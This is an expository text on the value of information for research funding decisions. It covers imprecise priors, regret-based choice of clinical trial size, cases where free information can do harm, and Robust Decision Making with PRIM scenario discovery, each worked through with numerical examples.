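Suppose the set consists of a few corner priors $G_1, \dots, G_K$ and all their mixtures. The EVPI is concave in the prior because it is a minimum of linear functions. Its value at a mixture is therefore at least the weighted average of its values at the corners, which is at least the smallest of those values. So the lowest EVPI in the set is at a corner.

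The highest EVPI can be at a mixture. To find it, the analyst looks for weights $w_k$ that are non-negative, sum to 1 and allow the largest $t$ such that

$$t \le \sum_k w_k\,E_{G_k}[R(a,s)] \quad \text{for every action } a$$

This is a linear program, which standard software can solve quickly. In the hazard example, the corners are $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.9$.

| Action | Expected $R$ at $p = 0.1$ | Expected $R$ at $p = 0.9$ | With weights 0.625 and 0.375 |
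|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 6.9 | 62.1 | 27.6 |
| Install | 25.9 | 33.1 | 28.6 |
| Restrict | 36.9 | 12.1 | 27.6 |
| Smallest (EVPI) | 6.9 | 12.1 | 27.6 |

The best weights correspond to $p = 0.4$, where carrying on and restricting are equally good. The EVPI there is more than twice as high as at either corner.

Iskandar also derives an upper limit on the width of the EVPI range. The width is at most the largest spread of $R$ for any one action, multiplied by the greatest distance between two priors in the set. In the hazard example, the spread is 85 and the distance is 0.8, so the limit is 68, while the actual width is 20.7. The limit is more useful when the priors are close together.

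These shortcuts can fail for partial or imperfect information. The hazard test that is right 80% of the time is worth nothing at either corner, because she would carry on at $p = 0.1$ and restrict at $p = 0.9$ whatever the result. At $p = 0.4$ it is worth 14.4. An analyst who checked only the two corners would reject a test that has some value whenever $p$ is between about 0.14 and 0.73.

Iskandar proves that the value of partial or sample information can be neither concave nor convex in the prior, so an analyst usually has to search inside the set of priors as well. If the same action is best under every prior before the study, however, the value is convex and its maximum is at a corner, though its minimum may still be inside the set.

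The hazard test also shows why it may be a mistake to ask each side in a dispute how much it would pay for research. Someone confident that $p$ is 0.1 and someone confident that it is 0.9 would both refuse to pay for the test. A funder who thinks either could be right, and puts $p$ between the two, might find the test well worth buying.

### A chemotherapy decision with twelve priors

Iskandar applies these ideas to a standard test model in health economics, which compares two ways of managing chemotherapy side effects. One is standard care. The other adds a drug that makes patients with side effects less likely to need hospital care, but costs more per treatment cycle. Patients in the model move between outpatient care, hospital, recovery and death. The net benefit of each strategy is its health gain minus its cost, with a year of life in full health valued at £20,000.

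The evidence allows three estimates of the drug's effect: one from the trial alone, one that pools the trial with other studies, and a conservative one that gives the evidence less weight. It also allows two estimates of patients' risk of needing hospital care without the drug, and two of the risk of dying in hospital. Combining these estimates gives $3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$ corner priors, and the full set also includes mixtures of these priors.

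The reference prior combines the pooled estimate of the drug's effect with a registry's estimate of the hospital risk and the pessimistic estimate of mortality. Under this prior, the drug is better by about £150 per patient and the EVPI is £329 per patient. Nearly all of this value comes from learning the drug's effect. An analyst who used only this prior would report a single figure without showing how much it depends on the choice of evidence.

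| Quantity | Value per patient |
|---|---|
| EVPI under the reference prior | £329 |
| Lowest EVPI in the set | £84 |
| Highest EVPI at any of the 12 corners | £349 |
| Highest EVPI in the set, including mixtures | £514 |
| Value of perfect information under the worst-case rule | £189 |

The value is lowest when the analyst relies on the trial alone for the drug's effect. It is highest under a mixture of two priors, with a weight of 0.37 on one that uses the trial-only estimate and favours the drug, and 0.63 on one that uses the conservative estimate and favours standard care. Under this mixture, the two treatments are equally good.

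To decide whether research is worthwhile, Iskandar compares these values with three possible thresholds.

| Threshold per patient | Verdict from the reference prior alone | Verdict from the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| £50 | Worthwhile | Worthwhile under every prior |
| £250 | Worthwhile | Depends on the prior |
| £800 | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile under any prior |

At a threshold of £250, the reference prior leads to a clear answer, but some other defensible priors lead to the opposite one. So would the worst-case rule, since £189 is below the threshold.

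At a threshold of £400, the conclusion would depend on whether the set of priors includes mixtures. If it contains only the 12 separate priors, no research is worthwhile, because the highest value is £349. If it also includes mixtures, research is worthwhile under some priors but not others. Iskandar includes mixtures without claiming that any particular weights are right. This seems reasonable when the funder does not know which body of evidence to trust, because it is natural then to give some weight to each.

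All these verdicts concern perfect information, which no trial can provide. Under the reference prior, a trial would be worth £97 per future patient with 20 patients per treatment, £243 with 150, and £320 with 2,000. Across the 12 corner priors, the largest trial is worth between £78 and £339, and including mixtures could widen that range. A threshold of £50 therefore does not justify every possible trial.

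The figures are simulation estimates for an illustrative model, and Iskandar notes that the result is only as reliable as the set of priors. He works for a company in the Medtronic medical device group and reports no specific funding for the study. His theorems can be checked by hand, and the hazard example agrees with them. The choice of 12 priors is harder to assess, because someone had to decide which sources were defensible before the calculation began.

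### From a range of values to a funding decision

Iskandar's three verdicts suggest a procedure for funders:

1. Find the highest EVPI in the set. If it is below the cost of any useful study, reject them all, because no study can be worth more than perfect information.
2. For each remaining study, find the lowest and highest EVSI. Fund the study if even the lowest value exceeds its cost, and reject it if even the highest does not.
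3. If the cost lies within the range, find the priors at which the value equals the cost. Then change one disputed assumption at a time to see which of them moves the study from one side to the other.
4. Ask the parties which side of that boundary they think is right, and look for a cheap way to settle it if they disagree.

A conclusive study of the hazard is worthwhile under every prior if it costs 3 and under none if it costs 25. If it costs 10, it is worthwhile only when $p$ is between about 0.17 and 0.75, so the parties have to decide whether $p$ lies in that interval. If a conclusive study of the safeguard costs 5, it is worthwhile only when $p$ is above a third. The parties may find it easier to agree on whether $p$ falls within these limits than on a figure for $p$.

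In the chemotherapy model, replacing the pooled estimate of the drug's effect with the trial-only estimate reduces the EVPI from £329 to £84. This change alone reverses the verdict at £250. Before paying for a new trial, a funder could therefore ask statisticians to examine whether the other studies belong in the pooled estimate. This might cost much less than a trial, but it might not settle the question.

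A budget may cover only one of two worthwhile studies. In the hazard example, the better choice then depends on whether $p$ is above 0.775. If the decision maker cannot find out, she can use minimax regret to choose. Choosing the hazard question loses at most 5 compared with choosing the safeguard question, when $p = 0.9$. Choosing the safeguard question loses as much as 15, when $p$ is anywhere from 0.25 to 0.4. The hazard question is therefore the safer choice by this standard.

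The calculation uses ordinary values, so it assumes that whoever acts on the results will choose the best action for the true $p$. If a regulator will follow the worst-case rule whatever the researchers think, the rule-based values of 4 and 9 apply instead, and the safeguard question should come first. A funder therefore needs to know how the decision maker will use the results.

### Choosing the size of a study by regret

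A decision maker can also use regret to choose the size of a study without any prior. Suppose she can repeat the hazard test with independent errors, and she measures regret separately for the case where the hazard is real and the case where it is not. In each case, she compares her expected loss with that of the best action for someone who knows whether the hazard is real but not whether the safeguard works.

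With no test, her best action is to install the safeguard, which has a regret of 25 in both cases. With one test, she follows the result. As before, a miss adds 60 to her expected loss and a false alarm adds 40. Each has a probability of 0.2, so her regret is 12 if the hazard is real and 8 if it is not.

With two tests, she can install the safeguard when the results conflict, which reduces her largest regret to 10.4. With three tests, she can follow the majority, which reduces her largest regret to 6.2. If she accepts a regret of up to 10, she should order three tests, and she can decide this without estimating $p$.

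*Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules* (Manski and Tetenov, 2015) applies this approach to medical trials. Researchers usually set the size of a trial by its statistical power. They allow a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a new treatment is better, choose a difference they consider clinically important, and enrol enough patients to have an 80% or 90% chance of detecting it. *Sufficient trial size to inform clinical practice* (Manski and Tetenov, 2016) describes power as at most loosely connected to effective treatment choice.

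They instead ask how many patients a trial needs to keep regret below a chosen limit $\varepsilon$, whatever the true success rates are. When two treatments' success rates differ by $d$, the regret is $d$ multiplied by the probability of choosing the worse treatment. Regret is largest at intermediate differences, because small differences matter little even if doctors often choose wrongly, and large differences are easy to detect.

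Suppose doctors choose the treatment with the higher success rate in the trial. With $n$ patients per treatment, a standard inequality due to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding limits the probability of a wrong choice to $e^{-nd^2}$. The regret is then at most $d\,e^{-nd^2}$, which is largest when $d = 1/\sqrt{2n}$. Setting that maximum equal to $\varepsilon$ gives a sufficient size:

$$n = \frac{1}{2e\,\varepsilon^2} \approx \frac{0.184}{\varepsilon^2}$$

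The inequality is conservative, so Manski and Tetenov also calculated the exact sample sizes for outcomes that are either success or failure. The table shows the number of patients needed per treatment. The significance test columns apply when doctors adopt the new treatment only if it is significantly better.

| Largest acceptable regret | Choose the higher success rate | 5% significance test | 1% significance test | Formula above |
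|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 145 | 3,488 | 7,963 | 1,840 |
| 0.03 | 17 | 382 | 879 | 205 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 138 | 310 | 74 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 33 | 79 | 19 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 16 | 35 | 9 |

Testing each treatment on one patient is enough to keep the expected regret below 0.15. If the treatments' success rates differ by $d$ and doctors toss a coin when both patients do equally well, they choose the worse treatment with probability $(1-d)/2$. The expected regret is therefore $d(1-d)/2$, which is never more than 0.125.

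The trial sizes in the first two columns of figures differ so much because of how doctors use the data. A significance test favors the existing treatment, so doctors who rely on it often reject a new treatment that is moderately better. According to *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019), a trial with 145 patients per treatment has a largest regret of 0.01 if doctors choose the treatment with the higher success rate and 0.05 if they use the 5% test. The test does worst when the new treatment is about 8 percentage points better, because doctors using the test then fail to choose the new treatment about 60% of the time. The small sizes are therefore right only if doctors and regulators will act on the higher success rate. If regulators still require significance, a trial with 145 patients per treatment could lead to worse decisions than a conventional one.

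Conventional power calculations also don't show the largest regret. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points needs 309 patients per treatment. At that difference, the regret from the 5% test is about $0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.02$. But the test misses smaller differences more often, and the largest regret is 0.034.

Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, describes MSLT-II, a trial in certain patients with melanoma, a skin cancer. It compared removing the lymph nodes near the tumour with monitoring them. The investigators assigned 971 patients to surgery and 968 to monitoring. Their power calculation treated a difference of 5 percentage points in survival as clinically important and accepted a 17% chance of missing it. Manski multiplies these two numbers to get an acceptable regret of $0.17 \times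 0.05 = 0.0085$.

He and Tetenov also counted lymphoedema, a swelling that surgery can cause, as a loss of 0.2 on a scale where surviving three years without it counts as 1. With these values, 244 patients in each group would have been enough to keep the regret within 0.0085, and a trial that small would have been cheaper and faster.

The investigators never stated a limit on regret, though. Manski infers one from the 17% chance they accepted of missing one particular difference. They may also have wanted precise estimates for purposes other than choosing between surgery and monitoring. But the inferred limit is not obviously too high, because if doctors used a significance test, the trial's design allowed a regret of 0.0085 at a difference of 5 points and possibly more at other differences.

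Choosing the limit is harder. Manski and Tetenov suggest the smallest difference in outcomes that clinicians consider important. A trial of seven drugs for high blood pressure used 0.15 for this difference and enrolled 178 to 188 patients per drug. By Manski and Tetenov's general bound for seven treatments, 81 patients per drug would have kept the regret within 0.15. But a regret of 0.15 means up to 15 extra failures per hundred patients, which is a lot if millions will take the drug.

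A limit per patient does not account for how many patients the decision affects or how much a larger trial would cost. The EVSI accounts for both but requires a prior. Someone without a defensible prior could still compare the cost of enrolling more patients with the resulting fall in the largest regret, multiplied by the number of future patients. This comparison is cautious because it values the extra patients as if the least favourable success rates were true.

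Enlarging a trial cannot make up for leaving out some of the people who will receive the treatment. If a share $\kappa$ of future patients could not have taken part, and we cannot assume that they respond as participants do, Manski and Tetenov's bound on regret includes an extra term equal to $\kappa$ times the full range of outcomes. If the trial excludes 5% of future patients, the bound therefore stays above 5% of that range however many others enrol. Recruiting even a few patients from the excluded group may then be more useful than enrolling thousands more from the group already in the trial.

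## When more information does not help

No study in the hazard example has had a negative value before subtracting its cost. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved the general result that free information never lowers expected utility or, in terms of losses, never raises expected loss. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, credit Frank Ramsey with a special case four decades earlier.

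The proof takes a few lines. Let $a^*$ be the action with the smallest expected loss today. After any result $y$, the decision maker can still take $a^*$, so her best action then is at least as good:

$$\min_a E[L(a,s) \mid y] \le E[L(a^*,s) \mid y]$$

Averaging both sides over the possible results gives

$$\sum_y P(y)\,\min_a E[L(a,s) \mid y] \;\le\; \sum_y P(y)\,E[L(a^*,s) \mid y] \;=\; E[L(a^*,s)]$$

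The left side is her expected loss with the study, and the right side is her expected loss without it. The EVSI is therefore never negative, and it is zero when $a^*$ remains a best action after every possible result.

For this to be a reliable guide to what a study will do for her, several things have to be true:

- She has a single prior and updates it by Bayes' rule.
- She is free to take $a^*$ whatever the result.
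- Her model is right about which states are possible and how the results depend on them.
- Her losses stay the same.
- Nobody else behaves differently because of the study.

### Ranges that widen with every observation

With a set of priors, an observation can make every probability of interest less precise. Hibshman and Weninger (2021), in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, give an example with two coins that are tossed independently. The first is fair, and the second lands heads with an unknown probability $h$, anywhere from 0 to 1. Before either toss, the probability that the coins match is $\tfrac{1}{2}h + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-h) = \tfrac{1}{2}$, whatever $h$ is.

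Suppose the first coin lands heads. The coins match only if the second also lands heads, so the probability of a match is $h$, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If the first coin lands tails, the probability is $1-h$, which has the same range. Either result replaces an exact probability with complete ignorance. Statisticians call this *dilation*. It cannot happen with a single prior, because the updated probabilities must average to the original one.

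*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) describes the same effect in a clinical trial. A fair draw gives one of two patients treatment I and the other treatment II. Before the draw, each patient has a probability of 1/2 of improving more than the other. After the draw, that probability depends on which treatment is better, so it could be anything from 0 to 1.

Dilation can make free evidence harmful. Suppose a bet pays 60 if the coins match and loses 40 if they don't. Before the first toss, its expected gain is 10 under every prior. After seeing the first coin, someone who follows the worst-case expected loss rule would decline the bet, because its lowest expected gain is now −40. She would decline whichever way the coin landed, so seeing it costs her an expected gain of 10. If she can predict this, she should be willing to pay up to 10 not to look.

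The philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argued that free evidence can harm an agent with imprecise beliefs in this way. As Iskandar describes their argument, the harm arises under the worst-case rule when the agent cannot adopt a policy of ignoring the evidence. In the coin example, the agent could physically ignore the first coin, but once she has seen it, her rule requires her to decline.

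One can defend her change of mind on the grounds that the probability of 1/2 came entirely from the fairness of the first coin, and after that toss she is in effect betting on a coin she knows nothing about. This explains why her range is wide after the toss, but it doesn't make it sensible to pay to avoid free evidence.

The most direct remedy is to choose a plan before the result arrives and stick to it. "Take the bet however the first coin lands" has an expected gain of 10 under every prior, and no other plan guarantees a higher expected gain. The formula for rule-based values in the previous section evaluates plans this way. But a plan can require an action that looks bad when the time comes, and by then a public agency may have a new head who won't follow it.

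*When Ignorance is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2004) gives conditions under which ignoring evidence is the right plan. In its example, a doctor must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis. The doctor knows how likely each disease is and then learns the patient's address, which may be correlated with the disease in an unknown way. Grünwald and Halpern prove that if the correlation could be anything and the loss depends only on the disease, ignoring the address minimizes the worst-case expected loss.

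The same applies in the hazard example. Suppose everyone accepts $p = 0.3$ for sites in general, and the decision maker then learns which region her site is in, without knowing how region and hazard are related. If she ignores the region, she carries on with an expected loss of 30. If she updates every prior, $p$ could be anything from 0 to 1 in either region, so she restricts under the worst-case rule, with a loss of 40.

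The result holds only if the decision maker knows nothing about the link. Grünwald and Halpern find that if she knows something about it, the right response depends on what one assumes about the imagined adversary who picks the worst prior.

A Bayesian would instead put a prior on the possible links. By Good's theorem, the evidence is then never harmful on average, provided the prior expresses her real beliefs. Grünwald and Halpern are concerned with priors that people adopt for convenience. Suppose a doctor knows that 45% of patients have tuberculosis and the rest have flu, and she wants to predict a new patient's disease with as few errors as possible. With no other evidence, she predicts flu. Patients come from two neighbourhoods, and she then learns that one earlier patient from the new patient's neighbourhood had tuberculosis. If she started with a uniform prior over the possible links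 between neighbourhood and disease, her probability that the new patient has tuberculosis rises to 0.52, so she predicts tuberculosis. If the address is irrelevant, her chance of error rises from 45% to 55%. With data on enough patients, Bayesian updating does almost as well as ignoring the address in the worst case, and much better in most other cases.

Sets of priors can also prevent people from learning. In another example from Hibshman and Weninger, an urn contains 100 balls, which are red, blue or yellow in unknown proportions, and someone draws balls with replacement. Her set has one prior for each possible mixture. If she draws a red ball, she can rule out the mixtures with no red balls, but her range of probabilities for the next draw otherwise stays the same, even after a hundred red balls in a row.

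Hibshman and Weninger propose assigning probabilities to the priors, then to those probabilities, and so on. They conjecture that almost all the distributions at the highest levels would agree, which would remove both dilation and the failure to learn. Their simulations support the conjecture, but they have not proved it. If they are right, the method would in effect supply a single prior. Someone who adopted a set of priors because no single one was defensible may not accept that result.

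Statisticians have also proposed other ways to update a set of priors. Gong and Meng compare three of them and find that two, Dempster's rule and the Geometric rule, can give opposite results on whether an observation widens or narrows a range. Dempster's rule would not help with the two coins, because it differs from ordinary updating only when the priors assign different probabilities to the observation, and here they all assign heads on the first coin a probability of 1/2.

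### When better experiments keep their ranking

If free data can do harm, a more accurate study may also be worth less than a less accurate one. One study is more informative than another if adding noise to its results would reproduce the other's. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) proves that, for one class of prior sets, the more informative study is worth at least as much to someone who applies the worst-case rule after seeing the result, whatever the losses are and whether or not she can randomise.

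The theorem applies to sets of priors that the paper calls partially identified. All priors in such a set assign the same probabilities to the facts that the data can reveal. They may differ on everything else, but the set must allow that part of the prior to be chosen separately for each of those facts.

The two-coin set is outside this class. Every prior in it makes the first coin fair, but independence requires the second coin to have the same $h$ after heads as after tails. A partially identified set would allow a different $h$ in each case. The probability of a match could then be anything from 0 to 1 from the start, so seeing the first coin would not widen the range. The decision maker would decline the bet whether or not she saw the first coin. Seeing it would do her no harm, but only because she had given up independence, the assumption that made the bet attractive.

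Outside the class, more data can lower the value of a decision. The previous section described an official who must approve or reject a policy whose effect on the target population averages zero under every prior. Suppose approval also brings a guaranteed benefit of 0.5. Without a study, the official approves, and the worst-case expected gain is 0.5.

A study that gets the sign of the effect right 60% of the time makes things worse. After bad news, the official fears that the effects are large, so the worst-case expected gain from approving is −0.1 and the official rejects. After good news, the official fears that the effects are small and approves with a worst-case expected gain of 0.7. The average over the two results is 0.35, which is less than the 0.5 without the study. A study that is right 80% of the time is still worth having because it raises the average to 0.55.

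In the hazard example, the theorem applies to hazard tests if people agree on $p$ and disagree only about how well the safeguard works when the hazard is real. It does not apply if they disagree about $p$, because they also disagree about how likely the test is to be positive.

### When someone has to act on the result

Good's proof assumes that the decision maker can still take her original action after seeing the result. Iskandar gives an example of what can happen when she cannot. A signal and a hidden fact are each 0 or 1, which makes four states. One action always yields nothing. The other gains 1 if the signal and the hidden fact match and loses 1 if they differ. The set of priors contains one under which they always match, one under which they never match, and all mixtures of the two. Under every prior, the signal is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

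Without the signal, an agent who follows the worst-case rule takes the safe action and is guaranteed 0. Now suppose she sees the signal and must take one action if it is 0 and the other if it is 1. If the signal and the hidden fact never match, half the time she loses 1, so her guaranteed value is −1/2. If she can ignore the signal, she takes the safe action as before and loses nothing.

The same can happen with a single prior. In the hazard example, at the starting beliefs, a test that is right 55% of the time has no value because the decision maker would restrict regardless of the result. If a regulation required her to carry on after a negative result, the test would raise her expected loss by 2.5. The requirement would not raise her expected loss if the test were right at least 60% of the time.

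Iskandar proves that, under the worst-case rule, information never has negative value if ignoring it is one of the available plans. He argues that analysts who set research priorities are always free not to act on inconclusive evidence. Some regulators and doctors have less freedom, because a law or professional standard tells them how to respond to a finding. Removing such duties would also have a drawback, since an official who is allowed to ignore weak evidence might also ignore strong evidence that is unwelcome. Setting a minimum accuracy before a result becomes binding would prevent the loss in the example, but only if people can agree on how accurate the test is.

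### Wrong models and unlisted possibilities

The expected loss in Good's theorem is an average over the decision maker's own probabilities. If those probabilities are wrong, a study can have a positive value in her calculations and still lead to worse decisions.

Suppose she believes that both the hazard test and the safeguard test are right 80% of the time. She values them at 10 and 4.4, so she orders the hazard test. In reality, it gives false alarms 20% of the time but misses a share $m$ of real hazards. A miss, which adds 60 to her loss, therefore has a probability of $0.5m$ instead of 0.1, and the true value of the test is

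$$0.4 \times 40 - 0.5m \times 60 = 16 - 30m$$

If it misses half of the real hazards, it is worth only 1, and she should have ordered the safeguard test instead. If it misses 60%, it raises her expected loss by 2. If she had known this, she would have ignored its results and lost only its price.

Robust experimental design means choosing a study that will still be useful if the assumed model is wrong. One approach is to list several plausible models and compare the studies under each. Suppose $m$ could be anything from 0.2 to 0.5, so that the hazard test is worth between 1 and 10, while the safeguard test is worth an undisputed 4.4. Someone who wants the highest guaranteed value would order the safeguard test. Someone who wants to minimise their largest possible regret would order the hazard test, which is at most 3.4 worse than the safeguard test and could be 5.6 better. Robust design therefore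 requires a decision rule, just as choosing an action does.

She could also study the model first. If she thinks $m$ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.5, the hazard test is worth 5.5 on average. Trying that test at sites where people already know whether the hazard is real could reveal $m$ before she chooses. She would then order the hazard test if $m$ was 0.2 and the safeguard test if it was 0.5, for an average value of 7.2, so finding out $m$ is worth 1.7.

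A researcher can also design a study to reveal errors in its own model. To estimate the slope of a straight line from measurements over a fixed range, the most precise design is to take half of them at each end. But such data cannot show whether the relationship is curved. Moving a third of the measurements to the middle would make a curve detectable, but if the relationship is straight, the variance of the slope estimate would be 50% higher. Robust designs therefore reduce precision when the model is right, and they protect only against errors that someone has thought of.

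Analysts cannot list possibilities that nobody has thought of. A value-of-information calculation gives any state missing from its table a probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule no result can raise that probability. Research that might discover such a state therefore appears worthless in the calculation.

Suppose that restricting the activity could drive people to a more dangerous substitute. An observer who has thought of this gives it a probability of 0.05, independently of everything else, and estimates the extra loss at 300. By the observer's calculation, restricting has an expected loss of 55, the highest of the three actions. The decision maker has not thought of the substitute, so she restricts. A study of substitutes would lead her to install the safeguard if the danger was real and restrict otherwise. By the observer's calculation, that would reduce her expected loss by 14.75,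 from 55 to 40.25, although the study has no value in her own table.

She could reserve some probability for "something else". London and Mohseni describe a similar catch-all for actions, which stands for every option the agent has not yet considered. Discovering a new option then means splitting the catch-all into more specific parts. But she would also need to estimate the loss from each action if "something else" is true, and how likely a study is to reveal it. She has little evidence for any of these numbers.

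Some theories describe how to revise beliefs after a discovery. London and Mohseni report the philosopher Richard Bradley's proposal, known as reverse Bayesianism, that the old possibilities should keep their relative probabilities when a new one appears. If the new possibility gets a probability of 0.05, two old ones at 0.30 and 0.20 fall to 0.285 and 0.19. This helps after a discovery, but a funder cannot use it to decide how much to spend on looking for one.

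### Refining one's own values

The losses in Good's theorem are fixed, but many people are unsure how much they would mind an outcome until they think about it in detail. London and Mohseni prove that thinking about it before deciding has a positive expected value under certain conditions.

In their model, the agent starts with a broad option and divides it into more specific versions. In the hazard example, "restrict" might mean closing every site at night or closing half of them completely. The decision maker hasn't yet considered these versions separately and puts the loss from restricting at 40. She expects that, on reflection, she would put one version at 30 and the other at 50, but she doesn't know which is which. She could then choose the better version and lose 30 instead of 40, so reflection is worth 10.

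In general, let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the utilities she will assign to the two versions after reflection, and let $q$ be the probability she will then give to the first version if she takes the broad option. London and Mohseni assume that the option's present utility $U_0$ equals the average that she expects to assign after reflection. They also assume that the two versions might turn out to differ in value. Then

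$$E[\max(u_1,u_2)] > E[q u_1 + (1-q)u_2] = U_0$$

because the larger of two different numbers is greater than any average that gives weight to both. If each round of reflection has a fixed cost and the expected gains shrink towards zero, the best policy is to continue until the next expected gain is less than the cost.

Reflection has strictly positive value here, whereas free information in Good's theorem may be worth exactly zero. The difference arises because the decision maker can choose whether to close the sites at night or close half of them. If a regulator will make that choice instead, reflection can help the decision maker only if it leads her to choose a different action, such as installing the safeguard.

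The assumption about averages also excludes people who expect reflection to mislead them, for instance because a persuasive adviser will be present. London and Mohseni limit their claim to working out commitments the agent already has, so it does not cover experiences that would change what she cares about.

Reflection can also help when values conflict. Someone torn between honesty and compassion may discover a way of telling the truth that is both more honest and more compassionate than any option she had considered, so she no longer has to weigh one value against the other. London and Mohseni prove that, under a mild condition, the probability of discovering such an option is positive. If she doesn't discover one, the dilemma remains.

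They give a similar example in which an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange. They could each take half, but if the arborist wants only the seeds and the baker only the rind, both can have everything they want. The people who disagree about how bad a restriction would be might likewise find a version that bothers none of them very much, but only if they object to different parts of it.

### When other people react

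The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that information can make people worse off because of how others respond to it. Suppose the owner of a plant wants to sell it. The plant is worth 100 to her if it has no hazard and nothing if it does, and the two are equally likely. A buyer can make better use of it, so it is worth 20 more to him in either case. They agree on the price halfway between the lowest she would accept and the highest he would pay.

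If neither the seller nor the buyer knows whether the hazard is real, the plant is worth 50 to her and 70 to him on average. They agree on a price of 60, and each gains 10.

Now suppose he knows she has tested the plant but cannot see the result. At any price below 100, she would sell only a plant with the hazard, which is worth 20 to him. At 100 or more, she would always sell, but the average plant is worth only 70 to him. He will therefore pay at most 20, and they trade only if the plant has the hazard, at a price of 10.

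| What the owner knows | Price | Owner's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| The result, and the buyer is unaware that she tested | 60 | 30 | −20 |
| The result, and the buyer knows that she tested | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Testing in secret raises her average gain from 10 to 30, as Good's theorem suggests. But her average gain falls to 5 if the buyer knows about the test, so she would be better off if she could prove she had never tested the plant.

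She can also solve the problem by letting him see the result. They would then agree on 10 if the hazard is real and 110 if it is not, and each would gain 10 either way. This works only if he can verify the result.

Making information public can do harm in other situations. Suppose exactly one of two plants has a fault that costs 100 to repair, and nobody knows which. The owners can agree to pay 50 each. If a public test identifies the faulty plant first, the other owner has no reason to share the cost. Before the test, each owner then faces an equal chance of paying 100 or nothing. The average is still 50, but anyone who dislikes risk would prefer to pay 50 for certain. The owners can avoid this problem by signing the agreement before the test, if it can be enforced.

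London and Mohseni argue that refining values can still help where information might not. They consider games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If one player divides an action into two versions, both players may prefer the same version, and the best equilibrium then has a positive total payoff on average. But this theorem concerns the players' total payoff, so one of them could still lose. It also assumes they reach the best equilibrium, and it does not apply to games such as chess, where the rules guarantee that one side's gain is the other's loss.

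Publishing a finding can also help the people who cause a risk. Suppose the hazard is a deliberate attack, and a study can show whether the safeguard works. The decision maker gains 9 from the study, as before. A second site has already installed the safeguard and cannot change its plans for now. If the study shows that the safeguard fails and this is published, the probability of an attack on the second site rises from 0.5 to 0.8, which raises its expected loss by 30. The probability of this result is 0.4, so a policy of publishing the finding adds 12 to the second site's expected loss. The published study therefore does more harm than good, even though its result is correct and the decision maker uses it well.

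If the researchers tell only the two sites, the gain of 9 remains and the second site is no worse off, but other sites that could have used the finding don't receive it. If $n$ sites can still choose their action and $k$ have already installed the safeguard, publishing is better than not doing the study whenever $9n > 12k$. Researchers could also wait to publish until the exposed sites have replaced the safeguard. However, attackers may discover the weakness in the meantime, and outside experts cannot check the result until it is published.

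## Stress-testing plans to find the assumptions that break them

The decision maker in the hazard example restricts the activity because she puts $p$ at 0.5 and $q$ at 0.6. If other people dispute those figures, she can ask which values of $p$ and $q$ would make restricting a mistake. Analysts use Robust Decision Making (RDM) to answer this kind of question for much larger problems. Unlike in predict-then-act analysis, they start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes this as running the analysis "backward".

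### The steps of the procedure

1. Frame the decision. The parties list the uncertainties they cannot control, the levers they can pull and the measures by which they will judge success. Analysts supply the relationships that connect these, usually as a computer model.
2. Propose a plan, often the one an organisation already has.
3. Run the plan through many futures. Each future is one combination of values for the uncertain inputs.
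4. Find the conditions that distinguish the futures in which the plan fails.
5. Compare the plan's strengths and weaknesses with those of the alternatives.
6. Revise the plan and test it again, until the parties settle on one.

The third step can be very large. Lempert (2016) describes a study of the Colorado River in which analysts tested strategies over 24,000 possible futures and tracked 26 measures of performance.

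RDM does not need a model that can forecast accurately. Lempert (2021), in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, distinguishes consolidative models from exploratory ones. A consolidative model combines all the relevant knowledge and, once validated, can serve as a stand-in for the real world. An exploratory model works out what would follow from each set of assumptions without treating any set as the right one. Nobody can yet validate a model of a region's water supply in 2060, but it can still show that a plan would fail if rainfall dropped by a certain amount.

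In the hazard example, the uncertainties are $p$ and $q$, the levers are the three actions, the relationships are the formulas for the three expected losses, and the measure is regret. Suppose the plan is to restrict, and an analyst draws values of $p$ and $q$ evenly from 0 to 1. She counts the plan as a failure when its regret exceeds 10, meaning that its expected loss is more than 10 above that of the best action for those values of $p$ and $q$.

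Restricting has a loss of 40, so it fails whenever another action has an expected loss below 30. Carrying on does when $p$ is below 0.3. Installing does when $p(1-q)$, the probability that the hazard is real and the safeguard fails, is below 0.05. The share of the square in which at least one of these is true is

$$0.3 + \int_{0.3}^{1}\frac{0.05}{p}\,dp \approx 0.36$$

### How scenario discovery finds the failures

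Scenario discovery is a statistical search for the few input conditions that distinguish the futures in which a plan fails. An analyst could plot the failures to find these conditions if there were only two inputs, but with ten or twenty she needs an algorithm. The most common one is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), according to *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026).

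PRIM looks for a box, meaning a range of values for one or more inputs. It starts with a box that contains every simulated future. It then tries cutting a thin slice from the top or bottom of each input's range, makes the cut that leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining futures, and repeats the process. The method is called "patient" because each cut removes only a little data.

Two numbers describe how good a box is:

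$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{failures inside the box}}{\text{all failures}} \qquad \text{density} = \frac{\text{failures inside the box}}{\text{all futures inside the box}}$$

A box with low coverage misses many of the ways the plan can fail, and one with low density includes many futures in which the plan works.

Suppose PRIM removes 10% of the remaining futures at each step. In the hazard example, it can start by removing the tenth of futures with the highest or lowest values of $p$ or $q$. Restricting fails in 5% of the futures with the highest $p$, 30% of those with the lowest $q$, 85% of those with the highest $q$ and all of those with the lowest $p$. PRIM therefore removes the futures with the highest $p$, where restricting fails least often. Removing those with the highest remaining $p$ is also the best choice at every later step.

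| Slices removed | Box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything | 100% | 36% |
| 1 | $p$ below 0.90 | 99% | 39% |
| 5 | $p$ below 0.59 | 93% | 57% |
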